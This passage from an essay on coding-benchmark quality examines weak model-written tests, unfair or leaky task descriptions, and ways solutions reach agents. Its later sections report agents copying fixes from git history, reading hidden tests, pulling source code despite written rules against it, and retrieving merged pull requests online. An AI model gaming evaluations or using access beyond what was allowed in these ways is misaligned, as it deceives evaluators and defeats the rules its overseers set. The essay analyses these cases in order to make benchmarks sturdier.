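Six models then wrote tests from the specification, without access to the program. The test writer in FeatureLoop has much the same job, though FeatureLoop adds a critic and rounds of repair. Only tests that passed on the original program counted towards the mutation score. In a separate run, the same models wrote the program from the same specification.

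| Model | Its tests that pass on the original | Mutants its tests kill | Existing tests that its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests pass on the original program, so running only this check would remove few of them. Yet even the best model's tests miss almost half of the mutants. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 pass on the original program at nearly the same rate, but their mutation scores differ by 18 points. Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote its tests. The share that passed rose to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The ProgramBench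 test writer could also run the original program, which presumably made its tests accurate without making them much stronger. The coverage loop and access to the source code may have done more to strengthen them.

The surviving mutants tend to involve combinations and unusual cases. For instance, the code-search tool ast-grep accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignores the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two and caught it. Another mutant produces a script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for an Elvish one. Claude Opus 5 requested an Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

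This is partly because the models write too few tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's collections are about a fifth the size of the existing ones. Raising the same model's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5% and its cost per program from $0.45 to $2.40. Combining tests from several models helped less. Together, the tests from Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol killed 59% of all mutants, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5's alone.

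These percentages depend heavily on the choice of mutants. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), tests by several models scored above 90%. Each of those tests covered a single class, a small unit of code, and the mutants came from Cosmic Ray, a tool that makes simple mechanical changes such as swapping a plus for a minus. Egashira and colleagues instead chose mutants that hardly any test detects. A real failed attempt usually gets more than one thing wrong and is easier to catch, so a score of 55% doesn't mean that 45% of wrong solutions would pass. I trust the comparison between models more than the absolute numbers.

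TestSuiteBench also can't show what the ProgramBench tests miss, because Egashira and colleagues discarded any mutant that its intended ProgramBench test failed to kill. Those tests therefore score 100% by construction.

### Many tests of the same thing

All of these checks would also keep a test that repeats another. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* lists duplication among the faults its version is designed to avoid, along with environment defects, unfair tests, and ways to earn credit without doing the task. The company has its own 50-task version of the benchmark to promote, so it has a reason to stress the original's faults. Still, duplication is a plausible result of asking a model for hundreds of tests. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* makes the related complaint that a model can easily list a program's options and produce endless combinations of them.

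Duplicate tests matter when an agent gets partial credit. If 300 of a task's 770 tests checked the help text in slightly different ways, a program that only printed the right help text would score 39%. Duplicates do not affect the resolved rate, the main measure in ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is not a reliable measure of how much of the program works.

Vetto's own pipeline has five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts. It applies the same checks with the original program and a dummy, then removes tests that repeat one another or that a broader test already includes. Removing these tests should make partial scores fairer, but behaviour that all the attempts overlooked remains untested.

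### Bugs and accidents copied from the original

Tests whose expected outputs are recorded from running code copy its bugs, like the test in the FeatureLoop example that expects 60 for "90s". The buggy code passes such a test every time, and a dummy fails it. A mutant that repaired the bug would also fail, and would be counted as a fault the test had caught. Only an independent correct solution could reveal the mistake by failing the test, and the pipeline would probably mark that solution wrong.

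Yang and colleagues accept this deliberately. They treat the original, quirks included, as the complete specification, because the evaluated agent's task is to reproduce it and the agent can run it as often as it likes. They argue that separating meaningful behaviour from accidents of the implementation is too subjective to do at scale. This position is reasonable for a copying task but harder to defend if the agent has to work from a written description, because the task is then underspecified unless the description includes the quirks.

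TestSuiteBench has this problem, as Egashira and colleagues acknowledge. To improve their specifications, they had agents write programs and tests from each draft, and a model decided whether each failure was the fault of the draft or the new code. The model was told to always treat the original program's behaviour as correct. If a sensible new program failed because the original had a bug, the model could only fault the new program or the draft, and faulting the draft could lead to the bug being written into the specification.

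Some of the accidents were obvious. In 20 cases, the specification gave the exact source-code location of an error, as in a crash message naming line 24 of `main.rs`. Some ProgramBench tests required these messages. An agent that rebuilt such a program in Python would have no `main.rs`, so it would have to print a false location to pass. Egashira and colleagues removed these tests and blanked out the locations.

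Yang and colleagues had looked for a different kind of unfair test. They report that their own audit of all 200 tasks found no test using an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. They also identified five tasks whose results might depend on details such as rounding, inspected those tests and found nothing wrong. They describe only this inspection as manual. Egashira and colleagues summarise the checking of the tests as partly manual and partly automatic.

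The audit seems to have missed at least one case. According to *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two subcommands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that appear nowhere in the documentation the evaluated agent receives. An agent could discover them by running the program only if it guessed their names.

A few tests that are impossible to pass can spoil a benchmark that requires every test to pass. If one test in a thousand were impossible, and these tests were scattered at random, a task with 770 tests would have a 54% chance of containing at least one. When ProgramBench came out, none of nine models had resolved any task, so nobody could tell from the scores how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to impossible tests.

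GPT-5.5 resolved cmatrix about a week later, as lead author John Yang recounts in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). Its program was entirely in Python, unlike the original, so the cmatrix tests accept at least one quite different program. But these tests barely check the animation, and a model may also remember parts of such a well-known program. In one of its four attempts, DeepSeek put the names of cmatrix's original authors at the top of its code.

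## When does a task description say too much or too little?

To judge whether a task description is fair, a person or a model has to read it alongside the tests and the reference solution.

*TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmark results, uses B(P) for the set of behaviours that the description requires and B(T) for the set that the tests check. In a well-formed task, everything in B(T) is also in B(P). If the tests check something outside B(P), the task is underspecified. In the calendar example, the error for "5x" is in B(T), but whether it is also in B(P) depends on how much a careful reader could infer from the rest of the library. Much of the argument over fair descriptions is about how much such a reader could infer.

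Like Dan and colleagues' definition of a valid task, this notation doesn't cover leaks.

### What the description writer has seen

A language model that can read the reference solution while writing a task description tends to reveal the solution, even when instructed not to. The patch is usually the fullest account of the change, so the model infers the required behavior from the code and then has to describe that behavior without describing the implementation. The patch also shows the cause of the bug, which a user's report often doesn't. Seeing the solution also makes it hard to judge which facts an agent would have had to discover.

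The prompt that Badertdinov and colleagues used to generate descriptions for SWE-rebench V2 shows how hard it is to stop a description from giving away the diagnosis. The model works from the patch, and the prompt forbids file names, line numbers, code snippets and symbols (the names of functions, classes and variables), as well as any account of algorithms, control flow or data structures. But it also requires a "Root Cause" section of one or two sentences. For `parse_duration`, a model following the prompt could write that the parser stops after the first unit. That arguably breaks none of the rules, but it tells the agent the cause of the bug, which the agent would otherwise have to find.

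The same prompt can produce descriptions with too little information because it doesn't include the tests. If a test imports `_split_pairs`, the model writing the description can't know that, and the ban on symbols would keep the name out anyway. Badertdinov and colleagues studied a sample of their issue-based tasks and found that the tests often relied on names missing from the text. They therefore use a second prompt, which includes the tests, to list the functions and classes that the new tests call, with their inputs and outputs and a sentence or two on what each one does. The list leaves out constants and small configuration values, so the agent may still lack a value that a test depends on.

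A model that writes a task description without seeing the solution or the tests can't leak either, but it also can't tell which of the details it leaves out will be tested. Developers make many small choices while writing a fix, such as the wording of a warning or the order of a list, and their tests often check for those choices. The issue doesn't include them because it was written before the fix. FeatureLoop avoids this problem by deriving its tests and its messages from one specification, but a pipeline that takes its tests from an old pull request has no such shared source.

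Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used a third arrangement in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 successive requests in Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each description from the hidden tests, with commit messages and issues as aids. It didn't have the developers' code, so it couldn't copy an algorithm from their patch, though a commit message might mention one.

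Writing the task description from the tests has its own drawback, because the tests show the right result for only a few inputs and the model has to guess the general rule. Given only a test that "1h30m" returns 5400, it might describe a function that converts hours followed by minutes to seconds. The test would then match the description perfectly, and nobody would notice that the test is weak, because the description no longer covers inputs like "1d6h".

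Cuadron and Gupta looked for omissions by having two models attempt every task blind, starting from the developers' code just before the change. Between them, the models solved 78% of the tasks. The team checked the rest for behaviour that the tests require but the description omits, then either rewrote the description or judged the task hard but fair and kept it. Models from three families also compared every description with its tests, and rewriting continued until all three accepted the same version.

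These steps all check for missing information, and the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer who wants more is to add it. The ten agents in the main experiment completed 95% of single requests on average, which one would expect whether the descriptions were complete or said too much.

### From a hint to the whole fix

Leaks differ a good deal in how much work they save. Here are five that someone could add to the calendar task, roughly in order:

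| What leaks | Example | What is left for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "The fault is in `parse_duration`" | Find the cause, choose a remedy, write it |
| Cause | "It reads only the first number and unit" | Choose a remedy, write it |
| Algorithm | "Find every number-and-unit pair and add them up" | Write it |
| Expected value from a hidden test | "`1d6h` gives 108000" | Possibly nothing, if the agent just returns that number for that input |
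| Full fix | "Replace `re.match` with `re.findall` and sum the results" | Type it in |

Hints can't be ranked in a fixed order, because the value of each one depends on the task. A user who calls `parse_duration` and gets a wrong answer will naturally name the function, which the agent would have found in seconds anyway. In a project with thousands of files and a one-line fix, finding the right location might be most of the work. The effect of giving an expected value also depends on the task. An ordinary bug report would include the fact that "1h30m" should give 5400, and would be worse without it. The number becomes a leak when working it out is the hard part of the task, or when the agent can pass by hard-coding it.

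In SWE-Bench Pro, where people wrote the task descriptions, one task concerns the encrypted email service Tutanota. The original instruction was to update the try-catch block (code that intercepts errors) around `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`. This reveals which function to change, where to change it and what kind of edit to make.

Dan and colleagues substituted a version that describes only behaviour. When the cryptography library raises a `CryptoError`, the error must surface as the application's own `CryptoError`, which the credential-handling code converts to `KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError`. The agent now has to find where to edit the code and decide what to change. It still gets a strong hint about the cause, because the new wording reveals that there are two different errors called `CryptoError`, and mixing them up is presumably the bug. It's hard to see how to state the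 requirement without revealing that.

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro required task descriptions to state every behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. Some of the descriptions they corrected were file-by-file accounts of the patch, and others contained expected values copied from the tests. Dan and colleagues treated very long requirement lists as a warning sign, because they were often transcriptions of the patch.

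If a test checks how the developers happened to write their code, the task description has to either omit a requirement or give away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with such tests.

In the engineers' final count, the main defect was a leak in 22 tasks and an unstated requirement in 141. Leaks were also harder to agree on. The engineers rejected 26 flags that claimed a leak, and they rejected this kind of flag more often than any other. This is probably because an unstated requirement makes correct code fail a test, whereas a leak only makes the task easier than someone thinks it should be.

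Deleting a hint takes less work than rewriting the task description. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, an auditor agent replaced implementation hints with the marker "HIDDEN" at 113 places in 56 tasks. The rest of the text stays the same, which limits the damage a careless rewrite could do. But the agent being evaluated can see from the marker that something specific is missing, and if the tests depend on the deleted detail, the description now leaves out information the agent needs to pass them.

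### The SWE-rebench V2 leak audit

Badertdinov and colleagues measured how often their generated task descriptions leak implementation details. They generated descriptions for 509 pull requests that SWE-Bench Pro also uses, then had a model judge whether each description added implementation details missing from SWE-Bench Pro's problem statement, requirements and interface list for the same change.

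| Judge's verdict | Descriptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 392 | 77.0% |
| Some leakage | 117 | 23.0% |
| Explicit solution (included in the 117) | 12 | 2.4% |

If the same shares held for all 120,000 generated tasks, about 28,000 would leak something and about 2,800 would contain an explicit solution. Badertdinov and colleagues release them as a lower-confidence resource for training, but leaks at these rates would be a serious problem in an evaluation.

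The figures depend heavily on which text the generated descriptions are compared with. A description counts as "clean" if it reveals no more than the SWE-Bench Pro original, whose requirements and interface lists reveal quite a lot. For example, the judge would have had to pass a generated description that told the agent to edit the try-catch block around `aes256Decrypt`, because the original Tutanota text contains the same instruction. A comparison with issues like those users write would probably find more leaks, especially since the prompt asks for the root cause.

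The comparison text could also produce false alarms. If the SWE-Bench Pro description omits something the tests require and the generated description includes it, the judge might count that useful requirement as a leak.

The judge may also have made mistakes, because it had to separate implementation details from requirements. Engineers overturned many flags in SWE-Bench Pro over that same distinction. The 2.4% figure for explicit solutions is probably more reliable than the 23.0% figure for hints, because an explicit solution is easier to recognise. However, the 2.4% is based on only 12 cases, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1.4% to 4.1%. The 23.0% could be much too high or much too low.

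None of this measures omissions. A description could get a clean verdict by being too vague to solve.

### How often the tests demand something unstated

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for omissions in two benchmarks with human-written descriptions and tests, SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. They ask whether correct solutions from several competent developers would all pass the tests, if the developers worked on the project and had read the description but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

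Their scale runs from 1 to 4. A task scores 1 if the tests check only what the description says, and 2 if they also check things a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error. It scores 3 if the tests require one valid choice among several, such as an exact message or a particular order. It scores 4 if they check how the developers wrote the fix, for instance by calling a private function. Tasks that score 3 or 4 count as overspecified, meaning that the tests specify more than the description does.

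One overspecified task comes from Django, a web framework. A user reported that a date-selection widget crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, month or day. The issue doesn't specify what the widget should return instead. For other invalid dates, the widget returns the submitted values, so a developer who studied the code might reasonably do the same here, but the hidden test accepts only "0-0-0".

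Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score every task from its description and tests, and flagged a task if both models gave it at least a 3. On tasks whose status they already knew, this procedure caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

The SWE-Bench Pro figure is surprising, since the added requirements and interface lists were meant to prevent this. The changes in SWE-Bench Pro are larger, so it's easier to leave something out of the description. Still, the result suggests that longer descriptions don't reliably solve the problem, even when people write them while looking at the tests.

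Aggarwal and Hu compared how the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified did on flagged and unflagged tasks. On average, 31% of the submissions resolved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged one. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap exceeds 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

Low scores alone don't prove that correct code failed, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. This time, 61% passed. Loosening a test also lets some bad patches through, however. When they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 32-point difference is better evidence than the 61% alone that correct code had failed the flagged tests.

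Estimates of how often this fault occurs vary. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of Agentless, a bug-fixing system, inspected the 300 tasks of a smaller SWE-bench subset and found that 10.0% lacked necessary information. OpenAI's reviewers flagged nearly four times that share of their larger sample. The samples differ, but some of the difference in estimates must come from different ideas of what an agent should work out for itself.

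### How much should a description state?

One approach is to require the description to state every behaviour that the tests check. Dan and colleagues gave their engineers this rule. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, loosens it slightly by also allowing the tests to check anything that follows from a standard convention in the field. A model enforces this looser rule by comparing the description with the tests. It has no access to the reference program, so it can't use the original code to fill gaps in the description.

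The other view is that noticing unstated requirements is part of a programmer's job. Someone who asks for a program that unpacks archives probably won't add that a malicious archive must not overwrite files outside the chosen folder, but they would be unhappy with a program that allowed it. If the description states this requirement, the agent only has to follow it, and nobody learns whether the agent would have thought of the danger itself. Tencent's WorkBuddy tasks follow this approach and use deliberately incomplete requests.

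Benchmarks differ widely in how much their task descriptions say. By Cuadron and Gupta's figures, a task in FeatureBench comes with about 4,800 words of description for a 790-line patch. A task in DeepSWE, which also asks for new features, comes with 302 words for a 701-line patch. An agent given 16 times as much text for a change of similar size is doing a rather different job, though the length of a description doesn't show whether the task is fair.

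The best evidence that a description should state everything comes from tasks that agents could solve only after someone added a missing fact. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent extends vuls, a security scanner, to list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test includes an application whose name the program can't read, stored in a folder called `Sample.app`, and expects the result "Sample". The original description said to preserve names exactly, trimming only whitespace. Agents returned "Sample.app" or an error message, and every configuration Dan and colleagues tried failed. After they added that the program should use the folder's name without its extension, all five systems they tested succeeded.

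They report similar results for a group of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Before the repairs, 18 of these went unsolved in every configuration. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15. The earlier failures were evidently not due to a lack of programming ability.

Even a better programmer probably wouldn't have inferred the missing fact in the vuls task, where the text suggested otherwise, or in the Django widget task, where the existing code suggests a different answer from the one in the test. *Longtail-SWE* has a similar case, in a task about accepting text in a second format, called a binary. In each of three runs, Claude Opus 5.5 added the new format and left the old one unchanged. The original tests also required the program to convert the old format into the new one, which the description never asked for.

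However, a benchmark that states every requirement can't show how agents handle unstated ones, and there is good evidence that they handle them badly. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes parts of an agent's instructions or makes them ambiguous. When the goal or context was missing, agents still respected the constraints in more than 90% of cases, often by stopping before they finished. Compliance fell to 46.6% when a constraint was ambiguous and to 4.7% when it was missing. Agents missing a constraint completed more tasks than those missing a goal or context, so they mostly completed the task but violated the constraint. In the configuration examined most closely, the typical violation was exposing sensitive data, which an agent should ideally avoid without being told.

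That 4.7% would mean little if nobody could have guessed the constraints, so the argument again depends on what a competent person would infer. Agents do sometimes meet unstated requirements. In four of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges wrongly flagged, the tests require details that the description doesn't specify, including an exact error message and the order of a list, yet nearly all the top submissions pass. The expected choice may be the natural one, or the models may have memorized the original fix.

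Even experts can misjudge what can be inferred from a task description. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) criticises another Django task because its test expects an error message to contain the exact text "invalid int value: 'twelve'", which the description never gives. But that text comes from argparse, Python's standard command-line parser. A fix that lets argparse generate the message gets the wording right without guessing, while a fix that writes its own message fails. Whether the test is unfair depends on whether a good developer would ever write that message by hand.

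It helps to sort requirements by where the agent could find them. *RepoMAS* (2026) distinguishes requirements that the request states, requirements that follow from the request or from standard knowledge, and requirements that the agent can discover only during the work, for example from a file or a failed check. *SpecGuard* (2026) adds a category for requirements that the agent could not determine however much work it did. Among 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests and descriptions conflict, it labels a disputed check "off-issue" if nothing in the description determines the answer. A second round of labelling on 60 of the tasks agreed with the first in 95% of cases, so at least this kind of sorting is repeatable.

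On this evidence, each school is right about only some requirements. A description should state arbitrary choices, such as "0-0-0" or the name `_split_pairs`, because an agent could only guess them by luck. It can leave out what the project's code or ordinary good practice settles, if someone has confirmed this with a blind re-implementation. If the standard is what a competent developer would infer, people are better suited to that check than agents, because an agent that misses a requirement may lack the skill being tested.

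Another option is to test separately whether an agent can find gaps in a description. *SpecBench* (2026) does this with design proposals from five open-source projects, including Kubernetes and React. The objections that contributors raised at the time serve as the answer key. No such key can be complete, because an agent may find a real problem that nobody mentioned.

Developers should report whichever approach they choose along with the score. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out, fixing a bug from the original issue and fixing it from a curated list of requirements are different tasks, and added requirements make the grading fairer but also change what the agent has to do. A single resolved rate also doesn't show which kind of requirement an agent missed. Separate results for stated and inferable requirements would show whether it failed to write the code or failed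 to realise that it was needed.

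## How else can the solution reach the agent?

Even if the task description doesn't reveal the solution, the agent may find it elsewhere. In the calendar example, the maintainer's corrected `parse_duration` might be in the project's history, in a copy of the library installed in the container, or on GitHub. The model may also have seen it during training. A reviewer would not find these leaks by comparing the description with the tests.

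Designers can close most of these routes by isolating the agent while it works, but isolation doesn't stop a model from reproducing a solution it memorized during training.

### Later commits in the repository

Most of these projects use Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. Going back to an old commit changes the files in the working folder, but the later commits stay in the stored history. Unless someone deletes them, the agent receives those commits too, including the one that fixes the bug.

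In SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks that extends SWE-bench to other programming languages, an agent could find the solution in the repository's local history. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that built the containers deleted later commits only from Python projects. For other projects, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. Some task descriptions also contained pull-request numbers, which an agent could use to find the right commit.

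After *Claw-SWE-Bench* deleted the later commits, none of the eight models it tested scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each model ran only once under each condition, so a drop of 2.0 points, or six tasks, could easily be chance. Chance alone is less likely to explain why none of the eight improved.

The Commit0 benchmark asks agents to rewrite code deleted from a library, but the deleted code was still in the repository's history. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that groups agents' actions and looks for patterns peculiar to one model. The tool showed that MiniMax-M2.5 took an unusual number of actions involving the history, and the records showed that the agent was copying the original code from there. After the maintainers collapsed the history into a single commit, the model's score fell from 50.0% to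 18.8%, while four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks after the change, and the other models each solved about two fewer.

The public containers of SWE-Bench Pro had the same leak. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that it raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. They also tried to reproduce 66 scores published by model developers. Five of these were above the range they measured, four of them on SWE-Bench Pro. Some published scores may therefore include copied fixes, though other differences in setup could also explain the gap.

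Designers can delete only the commits made after the task's starting point or replace the whole history with a single commit. The second is safer because older commits can also contain the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent with access to the full history that found a commit with exactly the change it needed, then followed it almost line for line. According to the paper, if a bug has broken something that used to work, an older commit to a different file may already show the fix. Tasks with artificially inserted bugs, like those in SWE-at-Scale, have a similar problem because the correct code existed before the bug.

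However, deleting the whole commit history removes the old commits that developers read to learn why the code looks the way it does. Reusing an earlier fix is also ordinary good practice. An evaluation meant to measure how well agents use this history would have to keep the older commits and accept some risk of leaking the solution.

### Files, packages and caches

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks. One record comes from a SWE-Bench Pro task about Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The task's container held a readable copy of the corrected code and the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 ran those tests, confirmed that its source files were identical to the corrected versions, and submitted the developers' own patch. Shao and colleagues recommend preventing this by running hidden tests in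 a separate environment that the agent can't read.

An agent may ignore a leaked solution, or use it without scoring higher. In one benchmark, a task about combining database tables had the expected results in a readable folder, but the agent ignored them and wrote a genuine solution. Counting readable files would therefore overstate how many scores are wrong. The file should still be removed, since the next agent might use it.

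They confirmed a problem in 14 of 130 records, but they had selected those records for looking suspicious, so the figures can't establish how common such leaks are in SWE-Bench Pro.

Building a program also leaves behind files such as intermediate build files and downloaded packages. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues at first had a model write a script to clean each container after the original program was built there. The scripts usually removed the source code but often missed caches and hidden files, which agents later found. Reminding the model about specific folders did not solve the problem, especially for C and C++ projects, which leave files in less predictable places.

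Yang and colleagues eventually built each program in one container and copied only the finished executable into a new one. This hides the source code much more reliably than a cleanup script, because nobody has to think of every place where a copy might be. The agent also can't read the executable, so it can't reconstruct the source code from it.

Most bug-fixing tasks can't use such a bare container, because the agent needs the project's source code and dependencies. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several partner institutions, describes searching build caches, source copies and installed packages for leaked answers. Even so, one agent reached material related to its task through packages that the model developers' own agent software had installed. The developers therefore also check what each agent opened and discard attempts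 that used a leaked answer.

Sometimes an agent can infer from a leftover program only that a fix exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The container included a newer version of jq without the bug. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it concluded that someone had already fixed it and started looking for the fix.

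### Identifiers that lead to the fix

An issue number or commit hash (the code that identifies a commit) can make the solution easy to find, even though it contains no part of it. Shao and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task's name includes the hash of the public commit it is based on. The agent downloaded the public repository, searched its history for the fix and copied the corrected files. It might have managed this without the hash, since the repository was public.

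In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of lookup. Their benchmark has 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent reads an incident report and must find the code that caused the failure. In early runs, the folder names included the original issue number, and the repositories still contained the later fixes.

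A program searched the agents' visible reasoning, commands and command output for the issue number. It flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. After Jiang and colleagues removed the later commits and renamed the folders, it flagged only 4 of 360.

An attempt could be flagged even if the agent didn't copy the answer. The 102 attempts contained 1,007 matches in command output and only 16 in commands, so at most 16 attempts used the number in a command. A match in the output could be the message attached to the fix or just a folder name. The scan would also miss an agent that found the fix without the number appearing. Jiang and colleagues read the records and confirmed that some agents had retrieved later fixes, but the drop from 102 to 4 doesn't show how many.

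The issue number seems to be of little use without the later commits. The instructions for two other agent programs still included it. Agents searched the project files for the number in 34 of 1,440 attempts, and none of those searches found the fix.

Removing the later commits isn't always possible. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from requests that Meta's developers made to a coding assistant. Each task starts from the current version of the company's code with the developer's change undone. But the agents still have access to Meta's version-control tools, because they can't work normally without them.

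If a request says "address the CI failure on diff D123" and D123 is the solution, the agent can look it up. Jha and colleagues therefore discard every request that cites the solution by its identifier. The solution is still accessible, however, and an agent could presumably find it by searching for the subject of the request.

### Open network access

Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access on ProgramBench, but forbade them to look up the source code and warned them in writing against cheating. Nine model judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then read the record of every attempt. A task was flagged if at least five judges found a violation.

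The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. Most of the violations were source-code lookups, which a written rule can't prevent as reliably as blocking access to the code. Some agents copied the original repository, while others obtained the code through a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software.

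For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as cheating. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not the code of the program itself. Five of the nine judges called this a violation. In another, it read the project's public documentation online, and only four judges called that a violation. Adding more judges wouldn't settle such cases, because the rule is unclear. Yang and colleagues decided to block internet access altogether, which makes most of these judgements unnecessary.

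The most direct evidence on bug-fixing tasks is in Jain's report from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. A model audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. In 57% of them, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it took the fix from the repository's history. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

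Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked the network, except for approved sites that distribute software packages. The scores changed as follows:

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual, open | Sealed | SWE-Bench Pro, open | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | (fell by less than 1 point) | |

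Copying raised the score by less than the 63% figure suggests. If 63% of the successes were copied, copied solutions account for about 55 of the 87.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score by only 14.1 points, so it could apparently have passed about three quarters of the tasks with copied solutions even if it hadn't looked up the fix. It may have remembered some of the solutions.

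There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model, and blocking the network also keeps agents from reading ordinary documentation. The containers were copies made before the SWE-bench maintainers removed later commits. Cursor also promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but it reports that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the report more credible.

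Opus 4.6 lost almost no points in Cursor's test, yet the ProgramBench judges flagged it on about a fifth of tasks. A model that gains little from an open network on one benchmark may still use it to copy on another. Cursor also saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

Cursor's network restriction leaves a gap, and Jain calls it a best-effort control. Sites that distribute packages may carry a later release of the project the agent is supposed to fix, and some ProgramBench agents got the original source code this way.

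### Memory from training

Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, found that some agents in security benchmarks took answers from their workspace, while others recalled the published patches. Isolation can stop agents from finding answers in the workspace but not from recalling them. Recall is also harder to detect, because an agent that remembers a fix can write it down without opening a suspicious file or website.

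Jiang and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-5.4 had seen the solutions in training by giving it incident reports without access to the code. They used the 66 reports that don't name the exact file or function at fault. The model identified 21.1% of the responsible functions when the issue number was hidden and 17.1% when it was included, compared with 46.7% when it could read the code. Given only the project's name and the issue number, it identified none.

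So the issue number doesn't seem to trigger a memorised answer, but a model might still recognise a bug once it sees the code, which this test can't detect. The 21.1% could come from memory, general knowledge of these well-known projects or clues in the reports. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation.

Yang and colleagues required agents on ProgramBench to use a different programming language from the original, so that they couldn't simply reproduce memorised code. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 scored lower, but all three GPT models improved. These results are hard to interpret because a model may be worse at the new language, or it may translate code it remembers.

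A better protection is to use tasks whose solutions the model can't have seen. Jha and colleagues keep replacing their tasks with recent ones from private code, and FeatureLoop uses requests that nobody has fulfilled. Inserting new bugs into public code protects less well, because the fix is to restore the original code, which the model may well have read.

### Why a cleaned task needs new checks

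Removing a leak can break the task. Suppose the calendar library's container includes a newer copy of the library because another package depends on it. Deleting that copy removes the leaked fix, but any tests that use the other package will then crash, so even the reference solution will fail. Deleting the Git history can also break the build, because some build tools read the project's version number from it. Cursor avoids some of these problems by restoring the history for grading, after the agent has finished.

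The Sage team therefore validates its tasks again after every cleanup. At a minimum, designers should repeat the usual check with the reference solution and the untouched code. The agent must also be able to build and run the project in the cleaned container, which checking only the grading environment wouldn't confirm.

A leak can also hide other faults in a task. If the hidden test imports `_split_pairs` and the description never mentions it, an agent that copies the maintainer's fix will use the right name and pass, so the task will look fair in trial runs. Once the leak is removed, an agent can pass only by guessing the name. Designers therefore have to repeat any trial runs or blind re-implementations done while the solution was accessible.

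Some of the points that Opus 4.8 lost on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's table may come from broken tasks, like those OpenAI found in that benchmark, that no agent could reasonably pass without copying the fix.

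## How well do models find faulty tasks?

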